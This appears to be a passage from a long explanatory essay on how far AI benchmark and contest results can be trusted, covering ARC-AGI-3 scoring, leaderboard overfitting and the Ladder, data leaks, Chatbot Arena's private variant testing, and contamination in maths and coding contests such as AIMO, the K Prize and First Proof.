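We can't work out how many games a model solved from either kind of score alone. A model that finishes every level of every game with twice the baseline number of moves scores 25 per cent. A model that plays at the baseline but always gets stuck after the third level of five scores 40 per cent without completing a game. Astra's 62.7 per cent could come from finishing every level with about 26 per cent more moves than the baseline, or from fast play on some levels and failure on others. To find out which, we have to look at the results for each level or at the replays that ARC Prize publishes.

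OpenAI gives an example in which the software affected whether Sol could finish a game, not just how quickly. On one public game, no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first of six levels. With retained reasoning and compaction, Sol completed all six. The official replay was therefore good evidence that Sol failed under the official conditions, but not that it was unable to solve the game. High scores can be interpreted with less caution, as long as nobody has built knowledge of the games into the software.

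The cap hides differences among top performers. Buntz (2026) reports in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter* that in its maximum-effort run with the adapter, Astra used fewer moves than the median human on 96 per cent of the levels it completed, and on average about half as many. The formula gives almost no credit for this, so a future model that needed half as many moves as Astra would score about the same.

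### Why full marks did not mean general intelligence

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announced that the model had saturated ARC-AGI-3 and quoted Greg Kamradt, ARC Prize's president, as saying that it had effectively reached human parity on the benchmark. ARC Prize said at the same time that it was "not claiming that it is AGI" (artificial general intelligence), and Knoop wrote that evidence of AGI was still lacking.

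These statements are compatible. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Chollet had argued in March that a true AGI would eventually solve these games, since ordinary people can. On this view, success on ARC-AGI-3 is necessary for general intelligence but not sufficient, the reverse of what Shieber said about passing Turing's test.

The way Astra played gives a more specific reason for caution. ARC Prize observed that it reduced each game to a few logical rules and invented its own shorthand for tracking the position and planning moves. This is impressive, because nobody had told it the rules, but the approach suits games in which a few rules explain everything and the same move in the same position always has the same result. Buntz reports that ARC Prize declined to treat saturation as proof of AGI because the games are bounded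 and deterministic, while much of what people learn to do is open-ended.

Results on other tasks support the same conclusion. The Next Web reports that Astra did worse than its predecessor in tests of banking support, scientific programming in Python and reasoning over long texts by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, although its Standard score on ARC-AGI-3 was eight times its predecessor's.

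## How far can a hidden test set and a leaderboard be trusted?

A hidden test set doesn't stay completely secret, because organisers reveal a little about it each time they tell an entrant its score. A team that can enter repeatedly will keep the changes that raised its score and drop the rest. After enough tries, its program may suit those particular questions better than others of the same kind, a problem statisticians call overfitting.

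Kaggle's usual remedy is to divide the hidden answers into two parts, as Blum and Hardt (2015) explain in *The Ladder*. Teams answer all the test questions without knowing which part each belongs to. During the contest, Kaggle ranks the teams on the public part, often about 30 per cent of the questions. After the deadline, it ranks them on the private part and awards the prizes by that ranking. Kaggle also limits how often a team may submit.

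### Climbing without learning

Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt, two computer scientists, showed how badly a public leaderboard can mislead. Suppose a contest has 12,000 yes-or-no questions, 4,000 of them in the public part. An attacker who knows nothing about the subject can do the following:

1. Answer every question by tossing a coin, submit the answers, and repeat this many times with new tosses.
2. Keep each set of answers that scored 50 per cent or more, and discard the others.
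3. For each question, submit the answer given by the majority of the sets that are left.

A random set of answers gets 2,000 public questions right on average, with a standard deviation of about 32. The sets that survive step 2 average about 2,025, so each has about a 50.6 per cent chance of being right on any public question. Because the sets err independently, a majority vote of 500 of them is right about 61 per cent of the time. After 1,000 random submissions, the attacker therefore scores about 61 per cent on the public questions but still about 50 per cent on the 8,000 private ones.

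With *k* submissions and *n* public questions, the attacker's gain over chance grows in proportion to √(*k*/*n*). Rounding the published scores helps only if the rounding is coarser than about 1/√*n*, which is 1.6 percentage points here. Kaggle rounded to five decimal places. When Blum and Hardt simulated the attack with these numbers of questions, the public score rose far above the private one.

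Hardt also estimated what the method might have achieved in the Heritage Health Prize, a $3 million contest to predict how long patients would spend in hospital. He adapted the attack to mix two candidate submissions at random. Within about 700 submissions, close to the 671 that one real team had made, the error fell from 0.462 to 0.452, enough to climb from 146th place to 6th on the public leaderboard. Hardt did not have the contest's answers and had to simulate them, so the ranks are rough. The climb would not have won any money, because the private part of the test set decided the prizes.

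The attack works only on questions that a guesser often gets right, so it would fail on ARC puzzles, where a random grid is almost never correct. A team could still use its public scores to choose between versions of a real program, which is a slower way of overfitting.

### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's solution is to give entrants less feedback. Their method, the Ladder, displays a team's best result so far and changes it only when a new submission is better by a set margin, η. If *R* is the error rate on display and *r* is the new submission's error rate on the public part, then

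new display = *r*, rounded to the nearest multiple of η, if *r* < *R* − η; otherwise *R*.

Suppose the display shows an error of 30 per cent and the margin is one point. A team that submits a program with an error of 29.5 per cent still sees 30, and can't tell whether its change made the program slightly better or much worse. The attacker described above has the same difficulty, because random guesses rarely beat the previous record by the margin.

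The proof relies on counting. An error rate can't fall below zero, so the display can improve only about 1/η times, and this limits the number of different histories of feedback a team could receive. With enough questions, it is unlikely that any of the programs a team might build in response has a misleading score. For a well-chosen margin, the displayed error is very likely to be within about

(log(*kn*)/*n*)^(1/3)

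of the true error of the team's best submission, apart from a constant factor. With 4,000 public questions, going from a thousand submissions to a million raises this limit by only 13 per cent. The attacker's gain under Kaggle's system would grow about 32-fold if a score could rise that far.

The limit is loose, at about 16 percentage points for 4,000 questions and 1,000 submissions, ignoring the constant. In the simulated attack the Ladder did much better, with an error no larger than luck would produce among that many random guesses. The guarantee covers only a team's best result, so entrants give up accurate scores for their other attempts.

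A good margin is hard to choose in advance, so Blum and Hardt also devised a version that calculates it from the data, as roughly one standard error of the difference between two submissions. They tried this version on 1,785 submissions from a real Kaggle contest on judging photographs. The rankings hardly changed, and in the private top ten only sixth and eighth place swapped. Little overfitting had occurred in that contest, so the test shows that the Ladder does little harm to honest entrants but doesn't show that they needed it.

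They also checked whether the leading entry on the public leaderboard was really better than the next nine. After correcting for the number of comparisons, they found a significant difference for only two of the nine, so its lead over the other seven could have been luck.

### The luckiest entry

Luck affects the winning score even when organisers use a test set only once. Suppose 100 equally able entrants each have a 60 per cent chance of solving each of 50 independent problems. They solve 30 on average, with a standard deviation of √(50 × 0.6 × 0.4), or about 3.5. The best of 100 draws from a bell curve is typically 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so we should expect the winner to solve

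30 + 2.5 × 3.5 ≈ 38.7 problems.

That is 77 per cent, from an entrant whose true rate is 60. On 50 new problems, we would expect the same entrant to solve 30. More entrants make the exaggeration worse, and more problems reduce it:

| Equally able entrants | Expected best score, 50 problems | 1,000 problems | 10,000 problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 71% | 62% | 61% |
| 100 | 77% | 64% | 61% |
| 1,000 | 82% | 65% | 62% |

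A private test set doesn't prevent overfitting, because the organisers rank every team on it and pick the highest. The Health Care Blog's *AI competitions don't produce useful models* (2019) calls this "crowd-based overfitting" and argues that the winning program may not be useful for the task it was trained on, although a contest may still produce a good general design. Its author concedes that his statistics are wrong and says they are meant only to illustrate the idea.

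The assumptions behind the table are also too simple. Entrants often use similar methods and fail on the same problems, so their scores vary less than independent draws would. They also differ in ability, and the winner is usually better than average as well as lucky. But a small gap at the top is still weak evidence that one entrant is better than another. In ARC Prize 2024, the two highest-scoring teams were about two puzzles apart on a set of 100, and another set of that size could easily have reversed their order.

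### Little overfitting in 120 contests

Theory shows how much overfitting is possible, but not how much occurs. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019), by Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, compared public and private scores in 120 Kaggle classification contests, each with at least 1,000 submissions. If teams had overfitted to the public part of the test set, their public scores would have risen while their private scores lagged behind.

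Roelofs and colleagues found little sign of this. In the 34 contests scored by accuracy, the two scores generally rose together, and in most contests the average gap was within two percentage points in either direction. They also looked separately at the top tenth of submissions, where the teams that had adapted most to the leaderboard should have been. In one of the clearer cases, a contest run by the insurer Allstate with 24,532 submissions, the top public scores were too high by only about one point.

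In many contests, a stricter statistical test found more gaps than chance would produce. But with more than 100,000 test examples, even a tiny gap is statistically significant, so the overfitting may be too small to matter.

Five accuracy contests had larger gaps, but Roelofs and colleagues do not count any of them as clear cases of overfitting through repeated submission. Their appendix gives likely reasons:

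- Three had very small test sets. In one of these the public part had only 90 examples, and in another the private part had 100.
- One used brain recordings from only seven people, and the organisers had not divided them between the two parts at random.
- One used readings from a moving robot, which the organisers had cut into short sequences, so the two parts were not fully comparable.

Roelofs and colleagues tentatively suggest using at least 10,000 test examples. ARC Prize's final set has 120 puzzles and the first round of the Winograd contest had 60 problems, so the study provides little reassurance about these contests' results. The organisers did at least use the final questions only for the final scoring.

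The study also casts doubt on whether limiting submissions makes contests more reliable, but this goes further than the evidence allows because Kaggle was already limiting them. Teams knew that the private part would decide the prizes, so they had little to gain from inflating a public score. Blum and Hardt offer another explanation. If entrants use the leaderboard only to check whether a new version is clearly better than the last, they are in effect following the Ladder's rule themselves.

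### Baidu's extra accounts

The ImageNet organisers let teams test programs on their server outside the annual contest, but no more than twice a week. In June 2015 they announced that a team from the Chinese technology company Baidu had used at least 30 accounts to submit at least 200 times in under six months. The team had claimed a top-5 error of 4.58 per cent, lower than Google's 4.82. The organisers asked the team not to take part for a year. Baidu apologised and later dismissed the team's leader.

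Luck from the extra attempts can't explain much of that lead. With 100,000 test pictures, the standard error of such a score is about 0.07 percentage points. Among equally good, independent entries, the best of 200 would beat the average by about 0.18 points, and the best of the 48 or so permitted would beat it by about 0.15. The extra attempts would therefore have added only about 0.03 points to a lead of 0.24. But the team could also have used the feedback to tune its program, and outsiders can't tell how much it gained that way.

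Multiple accounts would weaken the Ladder too. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the test data needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant holds, so 30 accounts would require about 30 times as much data. Blum and Hardt suggest running one Ladder for each place in the ranking instead of one for each team, which works even if a team has several accounts.

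### Dates, decimals and other leaks

Leakage can spoil a contest even if nobody breaks a rule. The contest with the revealing file dates, run by the Breakthrough Listen search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI), also had a less obvious leak. Entrants had to detect artificial signals that the organisers had added to real radio recordings. According to Sculley and colleagues, the organisers carefully matched the average and spread of the two kinds of data, but generated the added signals with 16-bit numbers, while the recordings used 32-bit numbers. The lower precision left tiny differences in the averages, which were enough to tell the files apart without looking for a signal.

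Sculley and colleagues describe several other Kaggle cases:

- In a contest on detecting advertising fraud, the organisers sorted the data so that, among events with the same timestamp, the positive cases came last.
- In a contest on predicting how fast AI programs would run, the organisers shuffled two groups of data with the same random seed. Teams improved their scores by applying the order of one group to the other.
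- In an earthquake contest, a few teams found a research paper with a graph and summary statistics of the test data.

The method Roelofs and colleagues used could not have detected most such leaks. A file date that gives away the answer helps contestants equally on public and private questions, so the two scores agree and both are too high. The finding that contestants rarely overfit therefore doesn't show that they rarely exploited leaks.

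Some teams obtain the answers dishonestly. Slashdot's *Data Science Community Rocked by Pet Adoption Contest Cheating Scandal* reports that Kaggle disqualified the winners of a $10,000 contest meant to help shelter animals find homes. The team had collected test data from the pet adoption website and hidden its use of them. Roelofs and colleagues note that in a cancer contest, a team found the test data, including the answers, on a public website, so the organisers released a second test set.

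### A gold standard?

Despite so many failures, Sculley and colleagues want the field to treat AI contests as the gold standard for evaluating generative AI. They admit that a contest has "more ways to go wrong than to go right", but they point to the organisers' defences against cheating and to the thousands of competing teams, which quickly expose leaks. Many teams also attempt a new task at the same time, before its answers can get into anyone's training data.

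The safest contests collect entries before the answers exist. In CAFA 5, 1,625 teams predicted protein functions that laboratories had not yet determined, and the organisers scored the predictions months later against newly published findings. The organisers of the Konwinski Prize froze the submitted programs for three months, then tested them on software problems reported in the meantime. Other contests rely on newly written problems. Researchers can't repeat any of these tests exactly, but Sculley and colleagues think robustness is worth this loss.

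Sculley and colleagues consider several opposing views, including that new benchmarks appear almost daily and already supply enough fresh tasks. They reply that publishing a benchmark makes it invalid, which is a stricter claim than the evidence on ImageNet supports. When other researchers built a new set of test pictures, the models ranked in nearly the same order as before, despite years of reuse of the original set. Sculley and colleagues report this result themselves and say it deeply surprised them. They base their case for stricter rules on the risk of contamination in newer models.

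Another objection is that a deadline shuts out good late entries. One reply is that combining the submissions to a Kaggle contest hardly ever improves on the best ones, so the teams must have learned nearly everything they could from the data. This may be true of a fixed dataset, but it was not true of ARC Prize 2024. Within weeks, OpenAI's o3 preview far exceeded the winning score, though at a much higher cost.

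Sculley and colleagues think the field would learn less without shared, controlled tests, though they agree that specialised users also have to run their own. They disagree with people who believe that only performance in real use matters now. They also cite a contest with practical value. In four weeks, entrants achieved a 25 per cent improvement in predicting how quickly mRNA vaccines degrade, and their methods also worked on much longer molecules than those in the contest.

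All this supports the claim that Kaggle's methods make it harder to use stolen answers, at least when developers are willing to hand over their models. That is a narrower claim than "gold standard", a conclusion in which Kaggle's employees have an interest. Sculley and colleagues also consider whether a continuous public vote could do the job instead, but they think the tasks an anonymous crowd can supply are limited in novelty and rigour.

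### Ranking by votes

The best-known public vote is Chatbot Arena, a website that started in 2023. A visitor types a request, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. There is no answer key to steal, and visitors bring new requests every day. The site turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which on the usual scale works as follows:

probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((*score of B* − *score of A*)/400)).

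A model with a 100-point lead should beat its lower-rated opponent about 64 per cent of the time, and one with a 17-point lead about 52 per cent. Visitors vote for the answer they prefer, so a model can gain points with a pleasing answer that is wrong.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined data on 2 million of these comparisons. Most of the researchers worked at Cohere, and they disclose that the company had its own models on the leaderboard. They found that some companies tested many unreleased variants under disguised names and could then publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 variants in March 2025, shortly before it released Llama 4.

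This is the luckiest-entry problem with one company supplying all the entries. Singh and colleagues report in one passage that testing 20 variants in a simulation raised the best score by about 50 points, but in a summary in the same paper they give about 100 points for 10 variants. The gain depends on how much the variants' scores vary. A gain of 50 points from 20 variants implies a standard deviation of about 27, while 100 points from 10 implies about 65.

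LMArena, which runs the platform, argues in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the simulation used an arbitrary spread, and puts the real bias at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes. A rough check gives a similar figure. For evenly matched models, 3,000 votes leave a standard error of about 6 points, so the luckiest of 50 identical variants would score about 14 points too high. LMArena adds that the bias disappears as new votes arrive. If it pools them with the old votes, another 3,000 should halve the bias on average.

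Singh and colleagues also entered the same model twice under different names, and it scored 1,069 and 1,052. LMArena points out that the confidence intervals overlap, and a gap that size could easily arise by chance. But four other models ranked between the two copies, so chance was enough to move a model several places. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them.

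LMArena argues that any large gain must come from a better model, and that helping companies find their best model is good. The first point is fair if "better" means preferred by visitors, because new votes would remove a lead due only to luck, but it doesn't answer the complaint about unequal opportunity. Singh and colleagues saw no private tests by academic laboratories, whereas LMArena says any developer may run them if there is capacity, and that its policy had been public since March 2024.

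More testing also gives a company more of the visitors' requests to train on. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the data, while 83 open-weight models shared 29.7 per cent. When they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70 per cent in an experiment, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 similar requests, rose from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent, with little benefit on other tasks. LMArena objects that a language model, rather than people, judges the answers on ArenaHard. The experiment is therefore good evidence that developers can train a model for Arena-style requests, but it doesn't show how many places the model would gain in the real ranking.

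Singh and colleagues recommended publishing every score and limiting the number of private variants, for example to three at a time. LMArena's September 2025 policy still let all companies test several variants and see the results privately. Scores based on pre-release votes were marked as preliminary until enough new votes arrived. New votes correct for luck, but readers still don't learn how many variants a company tried.

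Meta's entry showed that the model on a leaderboard can also differ from the one a company releases. The platform said Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental Llama 4 on the leaderboard was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). It then added the version that anyone could download. Since April 2026, the platform, now called Arena, has required companies that want an early score to confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one they will release. It removes a model from the leaderboard if the two turn out to differ.

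## Do newly written problems solve the problem of contamination?

Once a problem and its solution are online, they may end up in a model's training data. *How Prompt Style Affects AI Accuracy and Speed in Competitive Programming* (2026) describes a possible example. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 attempted three tasks from the 2022, 2024 and 2025 International Olympiads in Informatics, a programming contest for school students. Its scores fell from the oldest task to the newest, while the average contestant's score barely changed. Solutions to the older tasks had had more time to spread online, but with so few tasks, it is also possible that the newest suited the model least.

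Organisers can keep their problems secret, but then outsiders can't check them, and every test of a commercial model sends the problems to the model's developer. Organisers can instead use new problems each time, as CASP has long done with unpublished protein structures. Three recent contests have tried this in mathematics and software.

### The AI Mathematical Olympiad Prize

At the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), school students write proofs for six new problems each year. In 2023 the trading firm XTX Markets offered $5 million for the first publicly shared AI model to reach gold-medal standard in a contest approved by the prize's organisers. It also funded smaller progress prizes, which the organisers award through Kaggle contests.

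In these contests a program gives only a whole number as its answer, so a computer can mark thousands of entries without reading a proof. In the first round the answer was the remainder after division by 1,000, as the entrant ironbar explains in *Data Understanding*. By the third, it could be any whole number up to 99,999, which makes blind guessing almost useless. A program can still find the number without a proof, for example by calculating a few small cases and assuming that the pattern continues, which would earn few marks at the IMO.

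The first round, in 2024, had 50 hidden problems about as hard as those used to preselect the American IMO team, according to AIhub. Team Numina solved 29 and finished first of 1,161 teams, winning $131,072, as ANP's *First AI Mathematical Olympiad Progress Prize Won By Team Numina* reports. In 2025 a team from NVIDIA solved 34 of 50 harder problems. NVIDIA's *Math Test?* gives the limits as five hours and four L4 graphics processors.

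The third round, which ended in 2026, allowed one more powerful processor, an H100, for five hours. Nitarach (2026), in *Model Capability Dominates*, describes an entry that worked like this:

1. It divided the remaining time equally among the remaining problems, which gave each a little under six minutes.
2. It ran eight attempts at a problem in parallel, using gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. Each attempt could run Python code.
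3. It stopped early if four attempts agreed.
4. It submitted the answer with the most votes, after giving confident attempts extra weight.

Voting works best when the attempts make different mistakes. If the average correlation between their errors is ρ, then *N* votes are worth only about

*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.3, eight votes are worth 2.6. Nitarach estimated the correlation on 19 problem runs and got a negative figure every time, which would mean that the attempts were already as varied as they could usefully be. But the estimate takes the success rate from the same votes, and the algebra then gives −1/(*N* − 1) however the votes fall. For eight votes that is always −0.143, so the figures reveal nothing about the errors.

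An analysis by the organisers, which Nitarach also cites, shows the weakness of voting more clearly. In 20 attempts per problem, gpt-oss-120b found the right answer at least once for about 45 or 46 of the 50 private problems. Nitarach's system averaged 39.3 on the running leaderboard. The comparison is rough because the leaderboard used different problems, but it suggests that correct answers often lost the vote. If a model gives the right answer 30 per cent of the time and one particular wrong answer 40 per cent of the time, a vote among hundreds of attempts will almost always choose the wrong one.

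Kosuke Nakago, an entrant from Sakana AI, calls such problems "easy to guess, hard to verify" in a talk of that title (Nakago, 2026). Nakago says that nobody reached 47 out of 50, the score needed for a further prize of about $1.5 million. Nitarach lists 46 as the top leaderboard score, but the final ranking differed considerably from the running one.

New problems protected the contest from memorised answers, but the same program could still score anywhere from 34 to 42, as Nitarach's did over 21 runs. Nakago thinks this variation favoured risky entries, since only the highest scores earn money. He estimates that if 200 teams submit a program with a lower average but more variable results, about four will reach 45 and almost certainly beat a steadier program with a better average.

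### Why IMO gold did not win the $5 million

In March 2025 the prize's organisers and OpenAI tested o3-preview on the second-round problems. Nitarach reports that commercial models solved all 50 with enough computing, while the best contest entry solved 34. Because the problems had been hidden, memorised answers probably do not explain the difference. The commercial models were stronger and had far more computing, but they were not public and were not bound by the contest's limits.

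The same restrictions matter for results at the IMO itself. In 2024, a Google system reached silver-medal standard by solving four of the six problems. In 2025, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each scored 35 points out of 42 (Chen, 2026, *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*), exactly the gold threshold (*google and openai get 2025 imo gold*). The Express Tribune reports that 67 of the 630 student contestants also reached that threshold.

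In 2026 the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu (RedNote) announced full marks. The Straits Times' *AI scores 100% at top maths contest* (2026) reports that companies received the problems only after the students had taken the exam, and had to submit their answers within a time limit. These are good precautions against contamination. But meeting the medal standard was only one of the prize's conditions. Google and OpenAI had not released their 2025 models for anyone to download, and neither had won a contest the prize's organisers had approved for the award.

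Openness has since become less of an obstacle. *Humanize Olympiad Agents* (2026) reports that Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, earned full marks on the 2026 problems with an open harness. NVIDIA also submitted a system based on its Nemotron 3 Ultra model to the 2026 olympiad. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) explains that the system wrote proofs in ordinary language, without internet access or external tools. Still, no one is reported to have won the $5 million. An entrant would have to repeat such a result in an approved contest, and the Kaggle rounds have allowed very little computation.

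A claim of gold-medal ability also doesn't guarantee success on the third-round problems. Nitarach cites the organisers' tests of a smaller NVIDIA model whose developers claimed gold-medal performance on the 2025 IMO. The model solved fewer of them than gpt-oss-120b, whether it had one attempt or a hundred.

### Software faults that nobody has repaired yet

In December 2024, Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, announced the K Prize, which offered $1 million for an open-source AI that scored above 90 per cent on a new version of SWE-bench (Konwinski, 2024, *konwinski prize*). SWE-bench uses real issues from the code-sharing site GitHub, such as a user's report that a function crashes. A program is given the report and the project's code, and must change the code so that it passes a set of tests. The original repairs are public, so a model may have learned them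 in training.

To prevent contamination, Konwinski closed entries to the first round of the K Prize on 12 March 2025, and the organisers built the test only from later issues. The round had 616 teams (Konwinski, 2025, *K Prize round one closed; what's next*). In July the organisers gave $50,000 to the winner, Eduardo Rocha de Andrade, whose program solved just 7.5 per cent of the test (Brandom, 2025, *A new AI coding challenge just published its first results*).

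At the time, the best score was 75 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a subset whose problems people had checked, and 34 per cent on the full set, according to All Global News' *AI Coding Challenge Results*. The fall from 75 to 7.5 per cent is weaker evidence of contamination than it looks, because the models, the issues and the computing power also differed.

The choice of issues can make a large difference to scores. Both SWE-bench sets consist of old public problems, yet their best results were 41 points apart. If the new issues were more like the full set, the gap to explain is 26.5 points rather than 67.5. That comparison is imperfect, because developers may not have tried the same programs on both sets.

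Limited computing power probably explains some of the rest. K Prize entries ran offline on limited hardware, and Digital Watch's *New benchmark exposes limits of current AI tools* describes the contest as a challenge for smaller models. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* reports that scores rose significantly in February 2026, when Epoch upgraded its harness and testing environments and increased the amount of text a model could use.

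Konwinski said he did not know whether contamination or harder issues explained the low score. TechCrunch's *A new AI coding challenge just published its first results* quotes him as hoping that later rounds would help, as entrants adapted to a contest every few months. If those rounds took place, their results have attracted little notice. Another low score could still be explained by contamination, harder issues or limited computing power. A better test would run one program with the same computing power on old issues and on new ones of similar difficulty. Difficulty could perhaps be judged by how much code the human repair had changed.

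### First Proof and unpublished mathematics

Mathematicians often prove a result months before they publish it, which gives contest organisers a supply of problems whose answers are known but not yet public. In February 2026, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues released ten questions from their own research in *First Proof* (2026), a public challenge that offered no large prize. They first posted the proofs in encrypted form, so that others could not read them but could later check that they had existed, and released the readable versions about a week later.

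The rules prohibited human mathematical help, but anyone could take part, and the organisers could not check whether entrants complied. OpenAI worked on the problems for a week with its newest internal models and "expert feedback" from mathematicians. It thought six of its ten proofs had a high chance of being correct, but other mathematicians soon questioned at least one. Howlett reports that in the organisers' own tests, the public models produced only two correct proofs, for problems 9 and 10 (*First Proof is AI's toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*, 2026).

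Even these problems were not entirely new. A nearly identical proof of problem 9 already existed. Martin Hairer, who wrote problem 1, had once posted a sketch of its proof on his website, and an archived copy was still online. The models still failed to complete that proof. Apart from problem 9, the organisers' tests produced only one correct proof, which was not already available in a very similar form.

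Abouzaid and his co-authors did not call this first set a benchmark, because it had too few questions and no formal grading. They controlled much more of the process in the second round, in June. Before choosing the problems, contributors tried them on commercial models through a service that promised not to retain the text. The organisers ran every entry themselves, with no human help and a 24-hour limit. They admitted only public models and harnesses that used them. Castelvecchi (2026) notes in *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* that this excluded Google's specialised system Aletheia and the full version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos, so the best score may not have been the best that any company could achieve.

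In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) describe grading modelled on a mathematics journal. They replaced the systems' names with animal names and sent each solution to two or three specialists. The possible verdicts were essentially flawless, minor revisions, major revisions and rejection. The top two counted as passes, so a proof could pass with a few errors if they were easy to correct.

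The best system was ProofCouncil, built by researchers at ETH Zurich and Aarhus University. It solves problems with ChatGPT and consults other companies' models when it gets stuck. Castelvecchi reports that it solved six of the ten problems, while Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* gives its score as six or seven because some answers were borderline. Seven problems received a passing answer from at least one of the four systems. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) warns against reading this as a score of 70 per cent, since no single system necessarily solved all seven.

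| Round, 2026 | Longest proof | Who ran the systems | Grading | Best system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | About 5 pages | Participants | Informal discussion | No official result |
| June | 8 pages | Organisers | Four verdicts from referees | 6 or 7 of 10 |
| October | 12 pages | Organisers | Separate scores for correctness, exposition and attribution | 9 of 10 |

In October the organisers introduced negative marks for wrong answers, while a blank answer scored zero. If a correct proof earned 1 and an incorrect one lost 1, a system with probability *p* of being right would expect to score 2*p* − 1 by answering, so it should answer only if *p* is above one half. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that Anthropic's harness, Siege, left five problems blank and solved three of the other five. An answer counted as correct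 if it averaged at least 0.5 on a scale from −1 to 1.

ProofCouncil solved nine problems, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved seven without a complex harness. First Proof (2026) gives the cost as $1,888 for ProofCouncil and $36 for Astra. A harness didn't always help. MerLean, another harness, solved only four problems, although First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) lists Astra as one of its models.

### What new problems leave unsettled

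Collecting problems after entries close, or taking them from unpublished work, makes it very unlikely that a model has memorised the exact solution, but the model may still have seen a closely related problem. Problem 2 in June resembled one whose solution its author had already published, and three of the four systems solved Problem 2 by adapting that proof. Some copied phrases and labels from the paper without citing it.

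Whether adapting an earlier proof is a shortcut depends on what the score is meant to measure. Mathematicians do it too, though they are supposed to cite the original, and a program that does it can be useful. But an adapted proof is poor evidence that the program can find a new idea. Problem 5 is better evidence, because one system's proof differed from the human one and impressed the referees. Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, told Castelvecchi that the unsolved problems tended to be further from the existing literature.

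Ten problems are also a very small sample. Even if the June problems had been chosen at random, six correct out of ten would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 26 to 88 per cent. They were not chosen at random, because the models that the contributors tried beforehand had failed on all ten. A mathematician therefore can't use the score to estimate how often a system would prove an ordinary lemma from a paper in progress.

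The organisers say that ProofCouncil and OpenAI's model each solved two more problems in October than in June. ProofCouncil rose from seven to nine. If both sets were equally hard and the system had not improved, 16 successes in 20 attempts would still put October ahead by two or more nearly three times in ten. The sets also differed in length and grading, and *From Solvers to Research* advises against pooling their results. The rise is suggestive, especially because both entries improved, but they share an underlying model, so their results are not independent.

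The IMO has an advantage here because hundreds of students attempt the same problems, so their results can be used to compare the difficulty of each year's paper. Full marks went to 5 of 630 students (0.8 per cent) in 2025 and 7 of 666 (1.1 per cent) in 2026, so the 2026 paper was probably not much easier for the strongest students. This makes it more likely that the best AI scores rose from 35 to 42 because the systems improved, although problems that are equally hard for people may not be equally hard for machines.

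More problems would help, but they are expensive. To estimate a success rate of about 60 per cent to within 10 points either way, we would need

1.96² × 0.6 × 0.4 / 0.1² ≈ 92 problems.

First Proof used about 30 referees for ten problems. At that rate, expanding it to 92 problems would require more than 270 referees. It would also require 92 unpublished proofs, and First Proof's founders estimate that a typical mathematician produces only a few suitable questions a year.

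Newly written problems also contain mistakes. FrontierMath is a collection of difficult problems that Epoch AI keeps mostly private. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) reports that Epoch found errors in 42 per cent of them, and therefore revised 135 of the 350 problems and removed 12. Many readers have a chance to find such errors in a public benchmark, but a new test has to be correct before anyone outside has seen it.

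Each set of new problems provides only one clean test, because First Proof publishes the problems and solutions after each round so that others can check the results and study the proofs. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) turned the June proofs into a benchmark for automatic graders and blocked GitHub and First Proof's website so that the models could not look up the referees' reports. Blocking these sites won't help with later models that have trained on their contents.

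The same model can also perform very differently on different sets of new problems. Kimi K3 was available within days of the 2026 IMO, so it probably did not train on those problems, and with a harness it earned full marks. In October, Humanize, another system built on Kimi K3, solved none of First Proof's ten problems, and every answer contained major errors. Some of the difference may come from the harnesses, but contamination can't explain it. Olympiad problems have short solutions that strong students can find in a few hours, while First Proof's may require arguments of up to 12 pages that draw on specialist research.

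## What happens when the prize pays for tasks that machines fail?

For First Proof's June round, contributors chose problems that commercial models had already failed to solve. Two other contests paid people for finding such failures. In the Inverse Scaling Prize of 2022 and 2023, entrants looked for tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones. For Humanity's Last Exam, experts wrote questions that the leading models got wrong.

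### Paying for tasks that get harder with size

Language models usually improve as developers give them more parameters, training text and computing power. McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Scaling*, describe the contest they ran to find exceptions. They suspected that models learning to predict text also pick up habits that make them worse at other tasks.

An entry consisted of at least 300 test examples, an argument for the task's importance, and results from OpenAI's GPT-3 models. The organisers then tried the task on models from Anthropic and DeepMind that entrants could not use, to check whether it depended on some quirk of GPT-3.

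The contest offered a grand prize of $100,000, five second prizes of $20,000 and up to ten third prizes of $5,000. It drew 50 submissions in the first round and 49 in the second, when earlier entrants could resubmit improved versions. The organisers awarded eleven third prizes, one more than the planned maximum, but no second or grand prizes because no task met the criteria for either. At the advertised rates, they paid $55,000 out of a possible $250,000.

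An entrant could easily have won by submitting wrong answers. If the answers to a set of simple true-or-false questions were swapped, better models would get more of them "wrong". To check for this, McKenzie and colleagues had crowd workers answer at least 50 examples from each winning task. The workers agreed with the submitted answers 98 to 100 per cent of the time.

### Copying a spelling mistake

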